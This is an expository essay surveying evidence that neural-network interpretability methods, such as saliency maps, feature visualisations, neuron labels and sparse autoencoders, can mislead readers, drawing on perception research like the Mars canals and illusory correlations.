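Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a general result for methods that are complete and linear. Linear here means that if a model simply adds up a separate function of each feature, a feature's attribution depends only on its own function. Integrated Gradients and SHAP, another popular method, both qualify. Take any two behaviours that a user wants to distinguish near a given input, such as rising and falling. The theorem shows that some pair of models has these behaviours but the same attribution.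 For any rule that decides between the behaviours from the attribution alone,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity,

where specificity and sensitivity are the rule's worst-case chances of being right about the first and second behaviour. Tossing a coin makes the two sides equal, so the attribution guarantees nothing better than chance.

The theorem assumes that part of the baseline lies outside the region the user is asking about, and that the possible models are flexible enough to change outside that region without changing inside it. Most neural networks in practical use meet both assumptions. The plain gradient avoids the problem for small enough changes, because it measures the local slope directly.

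The difficulty also arises in ordinary cases. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for very simple functions of the form axⁿ − x, where a is drawn from a bell curve, the attribution has the wrong sign between a quarter and half of the time, under a mild condition on the baseline. They also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and compared the attributions with what happened when they changed a feature. Integrated Gradients and SHAP performed close to random guessing. Gradients and two other local methods could do better on simple tabular data, but on images every method performed about as well as guessing.

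The image experiment treated single pixels as features, so its result applies to single pixels. Someone who reads a saliency map usually draws a conclusion about a whole region, such as a dog's face, and the experiment did not test such conclusions. For causal claims about one feature, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend the more direct approach of changing the feature many times and recording the output.

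*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), a preprint with a computer-checked proof, shows that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking of them by importance can be faithful, stable and complete. Suppose two features contain almost the same information. One trained model may rely on the first and an equally accurate one on the second, so a ranking that stays the same for both must be wrong about one of the models or leave the features unranked. This matters for conclusions about models in general, but someone studying one trained network can accept that another might have a different ranking.

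### Trained networks and the worst case

A defender of these images can reply that the theorems prove that misleading functions exist, not that training produces them. This reply has some force, especially against the theorem about feature visualisation. That theorem covers trained networks only in the sense of networks that fit some dataset as well as possible, and the dataset can be invented for the proof. Real networks learn from photographs and text, which may rarely lead to the misleading functions in the proofs.

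Geirhos and colleagues point out that their counterexamples are simple functions that a network could easily learn in training, but nobody understands training well enough to calculate how often this happens. Being simple makes the counterexamples plausible but doesn't show that they are common.

People can choose between extreme photographs with accuracy well above chance, so the images are clearly informative about the ends of a unit's range. Geirhos and colleagues see no contradiction between this result and their theorem. A way of interpreting pictures that happens to suit one unit would fail for some other unit with the same picture, but if such units hardly ever occur in trained networks, it will rarely mislead the reader. The poor results with less extreme photographs and the experiments by Bilodeau and colleagues are more worrying, because both involved networks trained in the ordinary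 way.

Some units may be safer to read than others. Geirhos and colleagues measured how sharply the optimisation path turned in its first steps for 84 units of InceptionV1. People found units easier to interpret when the path turned less in these steps (correlation with turning angle −0.36), which fits the idea that simpler functions are easier to read from their extremes. Straightness measured over the whole path showed no relationship with ease of interpretation, and the researchers call the evidence very preliminary.

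A direct test would look for the counterexamples in networks trained in ordinary ways. Researchers could collect thousands of units, find pairs with nearly identical feature visualisations, and measure how differently the two units in each pair respond to a random sample of photographs, including many that activate them moderately. Randomly chosen pairs would provide a comparison. If similar visualisations nearly always went with similar responses, the worst case would matter little for activation claims about such networks. If the units in many pairs responded differently, even the best readers would often be wrong about how a unit responds.

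This test would not settle claims about mechanisms. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that several incompatible explanations can fit the same network equally well, even when researchers study its internal activity instead of a picture. One reason is that a network may contain several pathways that can each produce the same output. Blocking one may then leave the output unchanged, even though the network was using it. To choose between the explanations, researchers need interventions whose results would differ depending on which explanation is correct.

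## Seeing patterns that are not there

An image can leave out information that readers need, but people can also read things into it in at least four ways. They see objects in noise, find associations they already expected, favour explanations that match their own, and draw general conclusions from a selected sample. These errors often occur together but have different causes, so a precaution against one may not prevent the others.

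### Objects in noise

In *Superstitious Perceptions Reveal Properties of Internal Representations* (2003), the psychologists Frédéric Gosselin and Philippe Schyns asked volunteers to look for the letter S in pictures of random noise. They told the volunteers that half the pictures contained an S, but none did. Each volunteer looked at 20,000 pictures and reported seeing the letter in many of them.

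These reports were wrong, but they weren't arbitrary. Gosselin and Schyns averaged the pictures in which a volunteer had reported an S and subtracted the average of the others:

C = mean(noise | "yes") − mean(noise | "no").

C resembled an S. If the volunteer had been guessing, the noise would have cancelled out and C would have shown nothing in particular. By chance, some of the noise pictures looked very slightly like the S in the volunteer's memory, and the volunteer had responded to the resemblance.

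Someone looking at a speckled saliency map or an ambiguous synthetic image may see patterns that are not there. Readers of network images tend to expect to find something because they assume that the unit has a meaning. A reader who has just looked at several units that respond to dogs may see a snout in a few curved lines.

Gosselin and Schyns did not compare experts with novices. Training may help readers avoid seeing false patterns, as it seems to help fingerprint examiners avoid false matches. But a reader who has learned dozens of categories of unit also has more shapes to find in an ambiguous picture. Nobody seems to have measured which effect is stronger.

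### The canals of Mars

In 1877, the Italian astronomer Giovanni Schiaparelli mapped a network of fine lines on Mars and called them *canali*, or channels. Other experienced astronomers drew them too. Percival Lowell, who founded an observatory in Arizona in 1894, mapped hundreds of canals and argued that intelligent beings had built them to carry water from the poles. Photographs from spacecraft in the 1960s and 1970s showed no such network.

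Edward Maunder, an astronomer at the Royal Observatory in Greenwich, suspected that observers who saw canals on Mars were joining up details too small to see separately. In 1903, he and J. E. Evans, the headmaster of a Greenwich school, published a test in which schoolboys copied discs that had markings like those on Mars but no canals. Boys close to a disc could make out the small details and boys far away could not see them, but many of those in between drew straight lines.

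Expectation probably doesn't explain the lines the boys drew, because they were not astronomers hoping to find canals. The human eye and brain apparently turn some barely visible details into lines. If so, the agreement among astronomers was weak evidence for canals, because people with similar eyes and telescopes would tend to make the same mistake. The five chick sexers likewise agreed about one photograph and were all wrong.

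Maunder and Evans had shown only that canals could arise in this way. The astronomer Camille Flammarion repeated the test with French schoolboys, who drew no canals, and Lowell dismissed the idea as the "small boy theory".

Experience did not keep the astronomers from seeing canals that were not there, and it may have made the mistake harder to correct. Lowell maintained that seeing the canals took practice as well as steady air, so he could blame the observer when other astronomers failed to see them. Eugène Antoniadi was already a skilled observer and had drawn canals himself. In 1909, a much larger telescope near Paris gave him a better image, which showed irregular patches where he had once seen lines and convinced him that the canals were an illusion.

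### Expected associations

Many psychologists in the 1960s used the Rorschach test, in which people describe what they see in inkblots, to identify gay men, because psychiatry then classed homosexuality as a disorder. For *Illusory Correlation as an Obstacle to the Use of Valid Psychodiagnostic Signs* (1969), Loren and Jean Chapman asked practising clinicians which answers they had noticed most often from gay patients. The clinicians mostly named answers with an obvious link to sex or femininity, such as women's clothing. Earlier research had not supported these signs. It had supported two less obvious ones, including seeing a monster in one of the blots, but the clinicians hardly ever mentioned them.

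The Chapmans then showed students a series of inkblots, each with an answer and a description of the person who supposedly gave it. They had arranged the pairs so that the obvious answers were no more common among gay men than among other patients. The students still reported the same association as the clinicians. Many kept reporting it when the Chapmans made the less obvious signs more common among gay men.

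Whether a sign is useful depends on the difference

ΔP = P(sign | condition) − P(sign | no condition).

If the sign is equally common in both groups, ΔP is zero and the sign carries no information. But people tend to remember cases where the sign and the condition occurred together, especially if the pairing makes sense to them, and to forget the cases they need to estimate the second term.

Readers of saliency maps can easily make the same mistake. Suppose that the maps highlight the dog's face in 80% of the photographs that a network classifies correctly and in 80% of those it gets wrong. ΔP is then zero, and the highlighting does not help to explain why the network gets some photographs right and others wrong. A reader who looks mainly at correct classifications would miss this and could conclude that the network succeeds when it relies on the face.

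Clinical experience evidently did not prevent this error. It probably did not cause the error either, because students with no such experience reported the same association. The clinicians recalled their own patients instead of taking the students' test, so the study can't show which group was more prone to the error. Clinicians may have learned little about these signs from experience, because they rarely found out whether a particular reading of an inkblot was right.

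### Explanations that match one's own

Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024), in *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, describe "explanation confirmation bias", the tendency to compare an explanation with the one you would have given and think well of it if the two match.

The researchers noticed this bias in themselves while preparing saliency maps, which highlight the most important words, for a language model that answers questions about a passage of text. They considered a map a good explanation when it highlighted the words they would have chosen, and felt disappointed and frustrated when it didn't. Yet a faithful map should look wrong to a person whenever the model relies on words a person would ignore. Judging maps by their agreement with human choices would favour an unfaithful map that highlighted sensible words.

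This kind of judgement can also influence how researchers make the images. Pafla and colleagues asked people to highlight the words that supported an answer, and people chose about 15 words on average. The machine maps scored every word and looked scattered, so the researchers displayed only the 15 highest-scoring words, partly to make the maps more like the human ones. This made the maps easier to read but hid some of the differences between the model and a person.

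In the main experiment, 136 people judged whether answers were correct. Half of the answers were wrong, and most participants saw an explanation with each one. They rated highlights made by people as more helpful than maps made by machine methods, including Integrated Gradients, although the researchers had told them that all the explanations came from an AI. Participants who saw the human highlights judged 72% of the answers correctly, compared with 81% for Integrated Gradients and 79% for no highlighting. The experiment shows that people can clearly prefer one kind of explanation without judging more accurately when they see it. It doesn't show that the human highlights did harm, because the differences in accuracy were not statistically significant.

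People who found the explanations more helpful also tended to do worse (r = −0.26). The experiment's design probably explains some of this correlation, because suspicion is an advantage when half of the answers are wrong. The experiment also did not test confirmation bias directly. A direct test would ask people to highlight the words they expected to matter, then show them maps that varied independently in how faithful they were and how well they matched those choices. High ratings for unfaithful maps that matched people's choices would be clear evidence of the bias.

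The 136 participants had no special training, so their results don't measure the effect of expertise. The researchers' account of their own reactions suggests that knowing how saliency maps work is not enough to avoid the bias. Experienced readers might be more prone to it because they have more definite ideas of what a network should be doing, but they have probably also seen more networks do something unexpected.

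### Patterns in a selected sample

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked for the meanings of neurons in Google's language model BERT by reading the sentences that activated each neuron most strongly. In their pilot experiments, which used one collection of text, many neurons seemed to have clear meanings.

Among questions from the website Quora, for example, neuron 221 in the last layer responded most strongly to those about the meaning of songs. Among Wikipedia passages, it responded most strongly to sentences that described events and began with a date, and in a collection of novels, to sentences about characters taking out an object, such as a business card or a walkie-talkie. A reader who saw the top sentences from only one of these sources would have had a plausible interpretation, but those from the other two would have contradicted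 it.

The explanation lies in how BERT arranges sentences. It represents each sentence as a vector of 768 numbers, and a neuron's activation is one of those numbers. More generally, one can choose any direction v and measure how far a sentence x extends along it, using the inner product ⟨x, v⟩. For any two sentences x and y,

|⟨x, v⟩ − ⟨y, v⟩| ≤ ‖x − y‖ · ‖v‖.

BERT tends to put similar sentences close together, and sentences that are close together have similar activations. If one sentence about song lyrics is near the top of a neuron's list of most activating sentences, others will probably be there too. The top ten will look consistent even if the neuron has no particular connection with songs. In another collection of sentences, a different cluster may extend furthest in the direction that activates the neuron.

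If this explanation is right, directions chosen at random should look as meaningful as neurons. Bolukbasi and colleagues tested this by reading sets of ten sentences and noting whether at least three of the sentences had something in common. Two of the researchers judged each set without knowing whether it contained the top sentences for a neuron, the top sentences for a random direction, or sentences picked at random.

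| Sentences in the set | Number of sets | Both saw a pattern | One saw a pattern | Neither did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron | 25 | 20 (80%) | 2 (8%) | 3 (12%) |
| Top ten for a random direction | 33 | 27 (82%) | 6 (18%) | 0 |
| Picked at random | 29 | 4 (14%) | 11 (38%) | 14 (48%) |

Random directions looked as meaningful as neurons. The patterns were mostly real, in that the sentences resembled each other, and the annotators found far fewer patterns among sentences picked at random. But even an annotator who described the ten sentences correctly would be wrong to conclude that the neuron detects whatever they share.

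The bottom row of the table shows that people also find patterns in sets that nobody selected for similarity. At least one annotator saw a pattern in 15 of the 29 random sets. The annotators reported a pattern in 19 of their 58 individual judgements, or about a third.

A random set of sentences can easily contain a real pattern by chance. If one sentence in ten has a certain property, such as mentioning a war, the probability that at least three of ten random sentences have it is about 7%. But an annotator will accept any shared property. With 20 independent properties that are equally common, the probability that at least three sentences share one of them is 1 − 0.93²⁰, or about 77%. Some of the patterns the annotators found in random sets, and perhaps many, were therefore probably real coincidences.

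Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend a simple precaution, which is to compare several collections of text. They found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four collections. They also looked for words that became steadily more or less common as a neuron's activation increased. Within a single collection, 23% to 30% of word-neuron pairs showed such a trend, but only 7.4% did so in both the novels and the Wikipedia passages. A neuron can therefore have a fairly consistent relationship with a word in one kind of text but not in another.

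These results seem to conflict with those of Bau and colleagues, who found that mixing the units of an image network at random greatly reduced the number of concepts they could match. However, both the networks and the tests were different. Bau and colleagues' overlap score penalises a label if the concept often appears without activating the unit, and a list of top examples can't reveal such failures.

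*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) gives the example of an imaginary neuron that responds to pets. In a dataset of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, the neuron is active for the dogs and the cat. These three pictures fit both "pet" and "animal", so someone who checks only the active examples would give both labels a perfect score. Dividing the overlap between what the label covers and what activates the neuron by the two sets combined, as Bau and colleagues did, gives "pet" a score of 1 and "animal" a score of 3/6, because "animal" also covers three pictures that don't activate the neuron.

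Expertise did not stop interpretability researchers from mistakenly seeing clear meanings in BERT's neurons at first. They corrected the mistake by collecting more data. Experience that consists mainly of reading the examples that activate a neuron most strongly may even reinforce this mistake. An experienced reader who knows about the problem can choose better tests, but nobody has measured how often experienced readers do so.

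### Networks with random weights

Researchers can test how easily a method produces false patterns by using it on something that lacks the structure in question. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis of the time found places in its brain where activity seemed related to the emotions in the photographs.

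The analysis had tested a great many small regions without correcting for the number of tests. If a test gives a false positive 5% of the time, the probability of at least one false positive in m independent tests is

1 − 0.95^m.

If there are no real effects, the chance of at least one false positive in 100 independent tests at the 5% significance level is more than 99%. A person who browses thousands of units and writes about the most striking one is doing something similar, although without a statistical test.

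The paper gives an equivalent example for a neural network. A BERT model with random weights processed 300 film reviews, and several correlations between its activity and whether each review was positive appeared significant. After a correction for the number of tests, they would probably no longer be significant.

In a second experiment, the researchers trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict whether a review was positive from the activity in one layer of BERT. Probes for the trained network did much better than chance at every layer. But at no layer did they do significantly better than probes for 100 copies of BERT with random weights, although the later layers showed an upward trend. In a test with parts of speech, such as noun and verb, only the middle layers of the trained network did better than the random networks. A probe that beats chance is therefore poor evidence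 that a network has learned something, since probes for random networks can beat chance too.

Sparse autoencoders can also find interpretable features in random networks. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) studied Pythia, a family of transformer language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights. They trained sparse autoencoders on the trained models and on versions with random weights, then sampled 100 features from each autoencoder. A separate language model wrote a label for each feature and used the label to judge whether highlighted words in new passages activated the feature.

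In the larger models, the labels for random networks often scored about as well as those for trained networks, but the gap was wider in the smaller models. Heap and colleagues also mention a study of transformers trained on chess games, in which sparse autoencoders found much more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones. The result for language models may therefore depend on how text is organised.

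As with the saliency maps that hardly changed when researchers randomised a network's weights, the resemblance was not complete. Features from random networks tended to respond to one word or a few words. Heap and colleagues measured this with the entropy

H = −Σ pₜ log pₜ,

where pₜ is the share of a feature's total activation that falls on word t in its top examples. (Strictly, language models divide text into tokens, which can be parts of words.) If all the activation falls on one word, H is zero. In the trained networks, entropy rose in later layers, which suggests that the features there were more abstract. In the random networks, features did not become more complex in later layers.

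A person reading the feature pages might notice this difference. The experiment shows that a high score for the labels is not enough to tell a trained network from a random one. A language model did the labelling and the scoring, so the experiment does not show that people can't tell the two apart.

### Partly random features

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the autoencoder instead of the network. They used trained language models, mainly Gemma-2-2B, and compared ordinary sparse autoencoders with versions in which some parts had to stay at or near their random starting values. One of these partly random versions scored 0.87 for interpretability (0.88 in the detailed results), compared with 0.90 for a fully trained autoencoder. The score is a language model's accuracy at predicting from a feature's label whether a passage would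 activate that feature, and guessing would give 0.5.

This version was less random than it may sound. The researchers let each feature's direction move during training as long as its cosine similarity to its random starting direction stayed at 0.8 or above. At the limit, the direction is

d = 0.8r + 0.6u,

where r is the random starting direction and u is a direction at right angles to it that training can choose. The learned part can be three-quarters as large as the random part. Training was also free to adjust the weights that decide when the feature is active, and a label describes when a feature is active. It is therefore not very surprising that such features had accurate labels.

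In a stricter version, the weights that decide which passages activate each feature were random and fixed, and training adjusted only the threshold and the direction. About 30% of its features still scored above 0.7. This is a more striking example of meaning without learned features, although the fully random weights produced far fewer good labels. The language model had been trained normally in both cases, so even a random mixture of its activity could reflect something it had learned.

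The partly random version also matched the trained one in an editing test, scoring 0.73 against 0.72. In this test, researchers change features to alter one fact, such as a city's country, without changing other facts about the city. Success at editing therefore can't show that an autoencoder has found the features the network uses. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate sparse autoencoders, but do not conclude that the method is worthless.

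They also made artificial data from 3,200 known features to check which ones an autoencoder found. Each data point contained about 20 active features, and some features were much more common than others. Four autoencoder designs each accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features. The fourth, called TopK, recovered 43%.

An autoencoder can reconstruct data well while missing most of the features, because a few features account for most activations. The researchers spread the features' frequencies evenly on a logarithmic scale from 10⁻⁵·⁵ to 10⁻¹·², so the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of activations. An autoencoder can do well by learning these and approximating the rest, and almost all the features the researchers' autoencoder learned were common ones.

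Even when every feature was equally common, only TopK recovered nearly all of them (99.9%). The other three designs recovered almost none, while still accounting for about two-thirds of the variation. A reader of feature pages has no list of true features to check against. The label on a page may correctly describe when the autoencoder's feature is active, even if that feature is not one of those used to make the data.

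### Real features that training did not create

A defender of sparse autoencoders can reply that the features found in random networks are not illusions at all. A network with random weights still does something to its input, and it can pass on structure that was already there. Heap and colleagues show how this works in a simple case. Suppose an input x is a combination of a few active features, listed in z, plus some noise:

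x = Dz + ε.

A layer that multiplies the input by a matrix of random weights, W, produces

Wx = (WD)z + Wε.

Multiplying by W gives the features new directions, WD, but the same few features are active. An autoencoder that could find them in x may therefore also find them in Wx. Real networks also apply operations such as replacing negative numbers with zero. In small experiments, random networks with such operations preserved this kind of structure and sometimes seemed to strengthen it. Heap and colleagues leave open how much of their result each effect explains.

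One of their comparisons supports this reply. A language model starts by converting each word into a vector, and even if that vector is random, it is normally the same every time the word appears. A random network can therefore respond consistently to "river", and an autoencoder can find a feature for it. When the researchers gave each word a new random vector every time it appeared, the labels scored close to chance, even though the rest of the network had its trained weights. This suggests that many of the interpretable features in random networks depend on each word keeping the same vector.

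The claim "this feature responds to the word 'river'" can be true even of a network that has learned nothing. The illusion arises only when the reader goes on to assume that the network learned the feature or uses it to produce its output.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* shows how to separate what a network's layers have learned from information already present in their input. In one experiment, the researchers tried to predict the latitude and longitude of places from a small Pythia model's response to their names. The trained model's vectors for the names accounted for about 45% of the variation in location before any layer had processed them, and still accounted for about 38% after passing through layers with random weights. The trained layers did better than the random ones, and the difference became clear towards the end of the network. That difference is evidence of what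 the layers had learned about geography, but the overall accuracy of the predictions mostly reflects information already in the vectors.

An experienced reader may be better at distinguishing these claims, and might recognise that a late layer full of single-word features is unusual for a trained network. None of these studies tested experienced readers on features from random networks. Researchers could do so by mixing these features with features from trained networks, without telling the readers which were which.

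## Testing one interpretation against the network

Networks with random weights can yield features that look meaningful, and the examples that most strongly activate a neuron can suggest a meaning it doesn't have. An interpretation therefore deserves little confidence until someone has tested it. To test it, a reader has to work out what the network would do if the interpretation were wrong, then check whether it does that.

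### Forty-six claims about game-playing agents

Some networks learn to play video games by trial and error, and researchers often use saliency maps to explain how these agents play. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey and colleagues searched 90 papers and found 11 that used saliency maps as evidence about an agent's behaviour. Those 11 papers made 46 claims, all of which treated the bright areas of the map as what the agent was focusing on, and 40 of which also offered explanations of its behaviour. One claim was that an agent in a racing game "celebrates in advance", because the bright area moved from the other cars to a countdown shortly before the agent reached its target.

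Researchers had tested only three of the 46 claims with further experiments. Annasamy and Sycara suspected that an agent had memorised its route in Ms. Pac-Man, so they added a pellet beside a path it had followed in training, and the agent went past without eating it. They also turned a formation of ships upside down in Space Invaders, where the agent kept shooting from the left as before and failed to clear the ships. Rupprecht, Ibrahim and Pal thought that an agent controlling a submarine had not learned to surface for oxygen, and in further games it died mainly of suffocation. All three results supported the original claims, but they are little guide to whether the other 43 would have held up under testing.

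Some claims would be hard to test as written. One paper said that an agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy, and Atrey and colleagues could not see how anyone would refute a claim about misunderstanding. A more specific version could be refuted. For example, if the agent treats divers as enemies, replacing a diver with an enemy should not change its actions much.

Atrey and colleagues recommend writing every such claim in one form:

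{concepts X} are salient ⟹ the agent has learned {representation R}, resulting in {behaviour B}.

In Breakout, a player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. A well-known claim is that agents learn to aim at tunnels through the wall. In this form, the claim is that the bricks are salient, so the agent has learned to identify a partly finished tunnel and therefore moves the paddle to hit the ball towards it. A sceptic can then see which objects to move and what behaviour to look for, though putting the claim in this form doesn't make the inference valid.

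### Changing the game instead of the pixels

Many saliency methods blur or cover part of the screen, which produces pictures that the game could never show. The network's response to such a picture may reveal little about how it plays. Atrey and colleagues instead used ToyBox, a set of Atari games in which researchers can change the game's state, such as the position of a brick or an enemy. The game then draws the screen as usual.

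A good test changes only what the claim is about. For instance, a mirror image of a Breakout screen still contains the same tunnel. Moving the player in a maze, however, can also change which enemies are nearby, so any change in play would have several possible causes.

To test the Breakout claim, the researchers moved the bricks sideways. If the agent had learned to recognise tunnels, the tunnel should have stayed about equally salient wherever it was. Instead, it became less salient when they moved the bricks left and more salient when they moved them right. Moving the ball and paddle left as well did not restore the original pattern. Saliency therefore depended heavily on location, perhaps because the agent had mostly seen tunnels in one part of the wall. The experiment mainly shows that the saliency map was poor evidence for the claim, since it did not test whether the agent aimed at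 the relocated tunnel.

The other two cases come from Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man. The displayed score was often as salient as the player's own character, which suggested that the agent used the score to guide its route. The researchers changed the score in four ways: resetting it to zero every few steps, replacing it with random numbers, freezing it, and making it count down from 3,000. All four changes affected how many points the agent earned, typically because it died early, so the score influenced its play. Yet the saliency of the score stayed close to its level in the normal game. With one type of map, the correlation between the change in points and the change in saliency was between 0.04 and 0.27, depending on how they altered the score. A correlation of 0.27 accounts for less than 8% of the variation. Some of the correlation may be an artefact, because the researchers set saliency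 to zero after an agent died.

The map correctly showed that the score mattered, but a person watching the map could not have told when a false score was ruining the agent's play.

The last case began with an impression that enemies were more salient when they were close to the player. In 1,000 frames of ordinary play, the correlation between distance and saliency was about −0.3 for two of the five enemies and weak or absent for the rest. When the researchers moved the enemies, every correlation was between −0.07 and 0.04. A second type of map was more misleading, with correlations of −0.19 to −0.32 for all five enemies in ordinary play and −0.13 to 0.13 when the researchers moved them. Watching ordinary play alone would have given some support to the idea that nearness made enemies salient.

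These experiments used one training method and two games, and the researchers say their choice of agent was arbitrary. The experiments show that plausible claims based on saliency maps can fail a simple test, but not how often such claims are wrong. According to *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), researchers still typically make maps for one agent in a few situations and interpret them by eye.

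*A Differentiable Atari VCS* (2026) argues that people can check an explanation only if they are studying a system whose true mechanism is available, and it offers a fully known Atari system for this purpose. That is a good reason to want such a system for scoring claims about mechanism, but causal claims can be tested without one. Atrey and colleagues did not know how their agents computed anything, but they could still find out what happened when the score changed.

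### Curve detectors

The most thorough successful test concerns a family of ten units in an early layer of InceptionV1. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) divides the statement "these units detect curves" into four claims: the units are activated by curves themselves, rather than by something that accompanies curves; they respond to many kinds of curve, whatever the colour or texture; they have no unrelated second function; and together they cover every orientation.

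Olah and colleagues list seven lines of evidence for these units.

| Evidence | Result |
|---|---|
| Feature visualisations | The images contain curves. |
| Dataset examples | The strongest photographs show curves in the expected orientation, and weaker ones show flawed curves. |
| Synthetic examples | Drawn curves activate each unit near its expected orientation. Straight lines and sharp corners don't activate it strongly. |
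| Tuning curves | As a photograph rotates, one unit's activation falls and the next unit's rises. |
| Incoming weights | The strong connections from an earlier curve unit lie along a curve. |
| Outgoing weights | Later units for circles and spirals use the curve units in the expected way. |
| Rebuilding by hand | Weights set by hand produce units that behave much like the originals. |

The synthetic examples, the tuning curves and the rebuilt circuit clearly went beyond looking, because the researchers made or changed something and the result could have contradicted them. Feature visualisation also involves an experiment on the input, but a person still has to say what the picture shows. Examining the weights is still a kind of looking. The dataset examples alone would have been ambiguous. Many of the photographs that most strongly activate unit 379, a member of the family, show clocks, so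 a reader could reasonably have called it a clock detector.

By drawing curves, the researchers could vary one property at a time. The best curves activated a unit by up to 24 standard deviations more than the average photograph did. To test whether the units responded to any shape with the right orientation, the researchers also drew angles and gradually rounded them. The units responded more strongly as the shapes became rounder. The tests also revealed a weakness, since barely visible changes in a curve could alter the activation by several standard deviations.

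Cammarata also tested the interpretation of unit 379 by sorting more than 800 images into curves, imperfect curves, curves facing the wrong way and images with no curve. He did this without seeing how strongly each image activated the unit. His labels matched the activations well, especially when the unit was very active.

There were exceptions, in which the unit was active but Cammarata had seen no curve. The researchers made attribution images showing which earlier units had contributed, found subtle curves in many of them, and suggested that the unit was better than a person at detecting curves. They may be right, as Cammarata had trouble with afterimages from looking at so many curves. But the attribution images depended on the network, so they lacked the independence that made the blind labels valuable. It would have been fairer to have a second person label the disputed photographs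 blind.

The exceptions matter because strong activations are rare. The unit is inactive in 89% of cases and usually only weakly active in the rest. The researchers therefore weighted each case by its activation and found that curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the unit's total activation. They attribute the remainder to labelling errors and noisy images, although something they have not identified could also contribute. Olah and colleagues accept that the units might have a rare second cause of activation.

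Researchers tested the proposed mechanism for detecting curves by rebuilding the circuit. *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs* (Olah, 2020) includes, in its answer to "How do we know we aren't fooling ourselves?", a small program that filled in the weights for hundreds of units over five layers. *Curve Circuits* (2021) reports that the artificial units approximated the natural ones on drawn curves with a range of sizes and orientations. The proposed mechanism is therefore sufficient to detect curves. The original units may do more, because the network also contains many smaller weights that the researchers don't understand, and a comparison on drawn curves would not reveal a response to something else.

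Removing part of a circuit tests whether the network relies on it. Olah reports in his talk that when the researchers removed a detector for right-facing heads and necks, the network misclassified animals facing right. Removing a detector that merely accompanied the classification would not have had this effect.

The investigation took months, not the week the researchers had expected. They say they understood the basics at first glance, and that a feature visualisation and dataset examples are usually enough for this. But curves were a favourable choice, because artificial curves are easy to draw and the units are close enough to the input for researchers to trace every step. In the next layer, a unit that looked like another curve detector turned out to respond to the tops of cups and pans seen at an angle.

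The ten units do not fully cover every orientation. Other units that respond to two orientations help to fill the gaps. Gorton (2024) later applied sparse autoencoders to the same early layers and found that at least some neurons that had seemed uninterpretable help to represent interpretable features. A list of only the easily interpreted units may therefore leave out part of how the network represents something.

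### Precision and recall of a label

Top examples can't confirm a label, because they leave two questions open. One is whether everything the label covers activates the unit. The other is whether the label covers everything that activates it. If we treat the label as a prediction that the unit will be active, the usual measures are

precision = (inputs that fit the label and activate the unit) / (all inputs that fit the label)

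recall = (inputs that fit the label and activate the unit) / (all inputs that activate the unit).

Some researchers instead treat the unit as a detector of the concept, which swaps the two names.

Suppose a unit is active on 200 of 10,000 photographs, and the nine that activate it most strongly all show terriers' faces. At least three labels fit all nine. The table gives invented counts for each label over the whole collection, along with the overlap score that Bau and colleagues used.

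| Label | Photographs that fit | Of these, number that activate the unit | Precision | Recall | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terrier face | 170 | 150 | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Dog face | 400 | 160 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.36 |
| Animal face | 1,000 | 190 | 0.19 | 0.95 | 0.19 |

"Dog face" describes all nine of the photographs that activate the unit most strongly, but the unit is inactive on 240 of the 400 photographs with dog faces. "Terrier face" is a much better label, though 50 of the photographs that activate the unit don't show a terrier's face.

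Plain accuracy would not show the difference. The label "dog face" correctly predicts whether the unit is active for 9,720 of the 10,000 photographs (97.2%), but predicting that the unit is never active would be correct for 98%. When a unit is rarely active, almost any label that covers few photographs has high accuracy.

Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 ways of scoring labels by damaging the labels and checking whether the scores fell. In one test, they removed a label from a random half of the inputs that had it, making it too narrow. In the other, they added the label to enough random inputs to double its coverage, making it too broad. The table shows how often some of the scores fell, averaged over units from image and language networks.

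| Score | Label too narrow | Label too broad |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7% | 0% |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% |
| AUC | 95.0% | 59.2% |
| Overlap | 93.6% | 99.8% |
| Correlation, ordinary sample | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| Correlation, half top examples | 87.8% | 60.3% |

Only five of the 18 scores, including overlap and ordinary correlation, passed both tests. Asking people whether a label fits the top examples measures only recall, so it cannot show that the label is too broad. Adding random examples doesn't fully solve the problem if half the sample is still top examples.

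The AUC result also matters for the experiments in which people chose between two photographs. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example ranks above a randomly chosen negative one, and Oikarinen and colleagues treat the photograph task as closely related. A reader who believes that a terrier unit responds to all animals could do very well if the choice is between a terrier and a building.

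A score can pass both tests and still be unreliable, since real labels can be wrong in other ways. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore also checked whether the scores could identify the right label for units with known functions, such as those for a network's output classes. Correlation did best, averaging 0.88 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.67 for recall.

### Features that miss their own examples

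Precision is difficult to measure for a language model's features because somebody has to find texts that fit the label but might not activate the feature. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, generated such texts by giving a language model 15 passages that activated a feature, but no label, and asking for ten new passages of the same kind. The feature's sensitivity is the share of new passages that activate it. Sensitivity measures much the same thing as precision, but an inaccurate label can't affect the result.

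They examined 2,061 features of Gemma-2-2B, of which 1,347 scored at least 0.9 on a standard automated interpretability test. Most of these were also sensitive, but 82 of the 1,347 (6%) responded to no more than half of the new passages, and 23 (1.7%) to no more than a fifth. A reader would probably label these features confidently but be wrong about most passages that fit the label.

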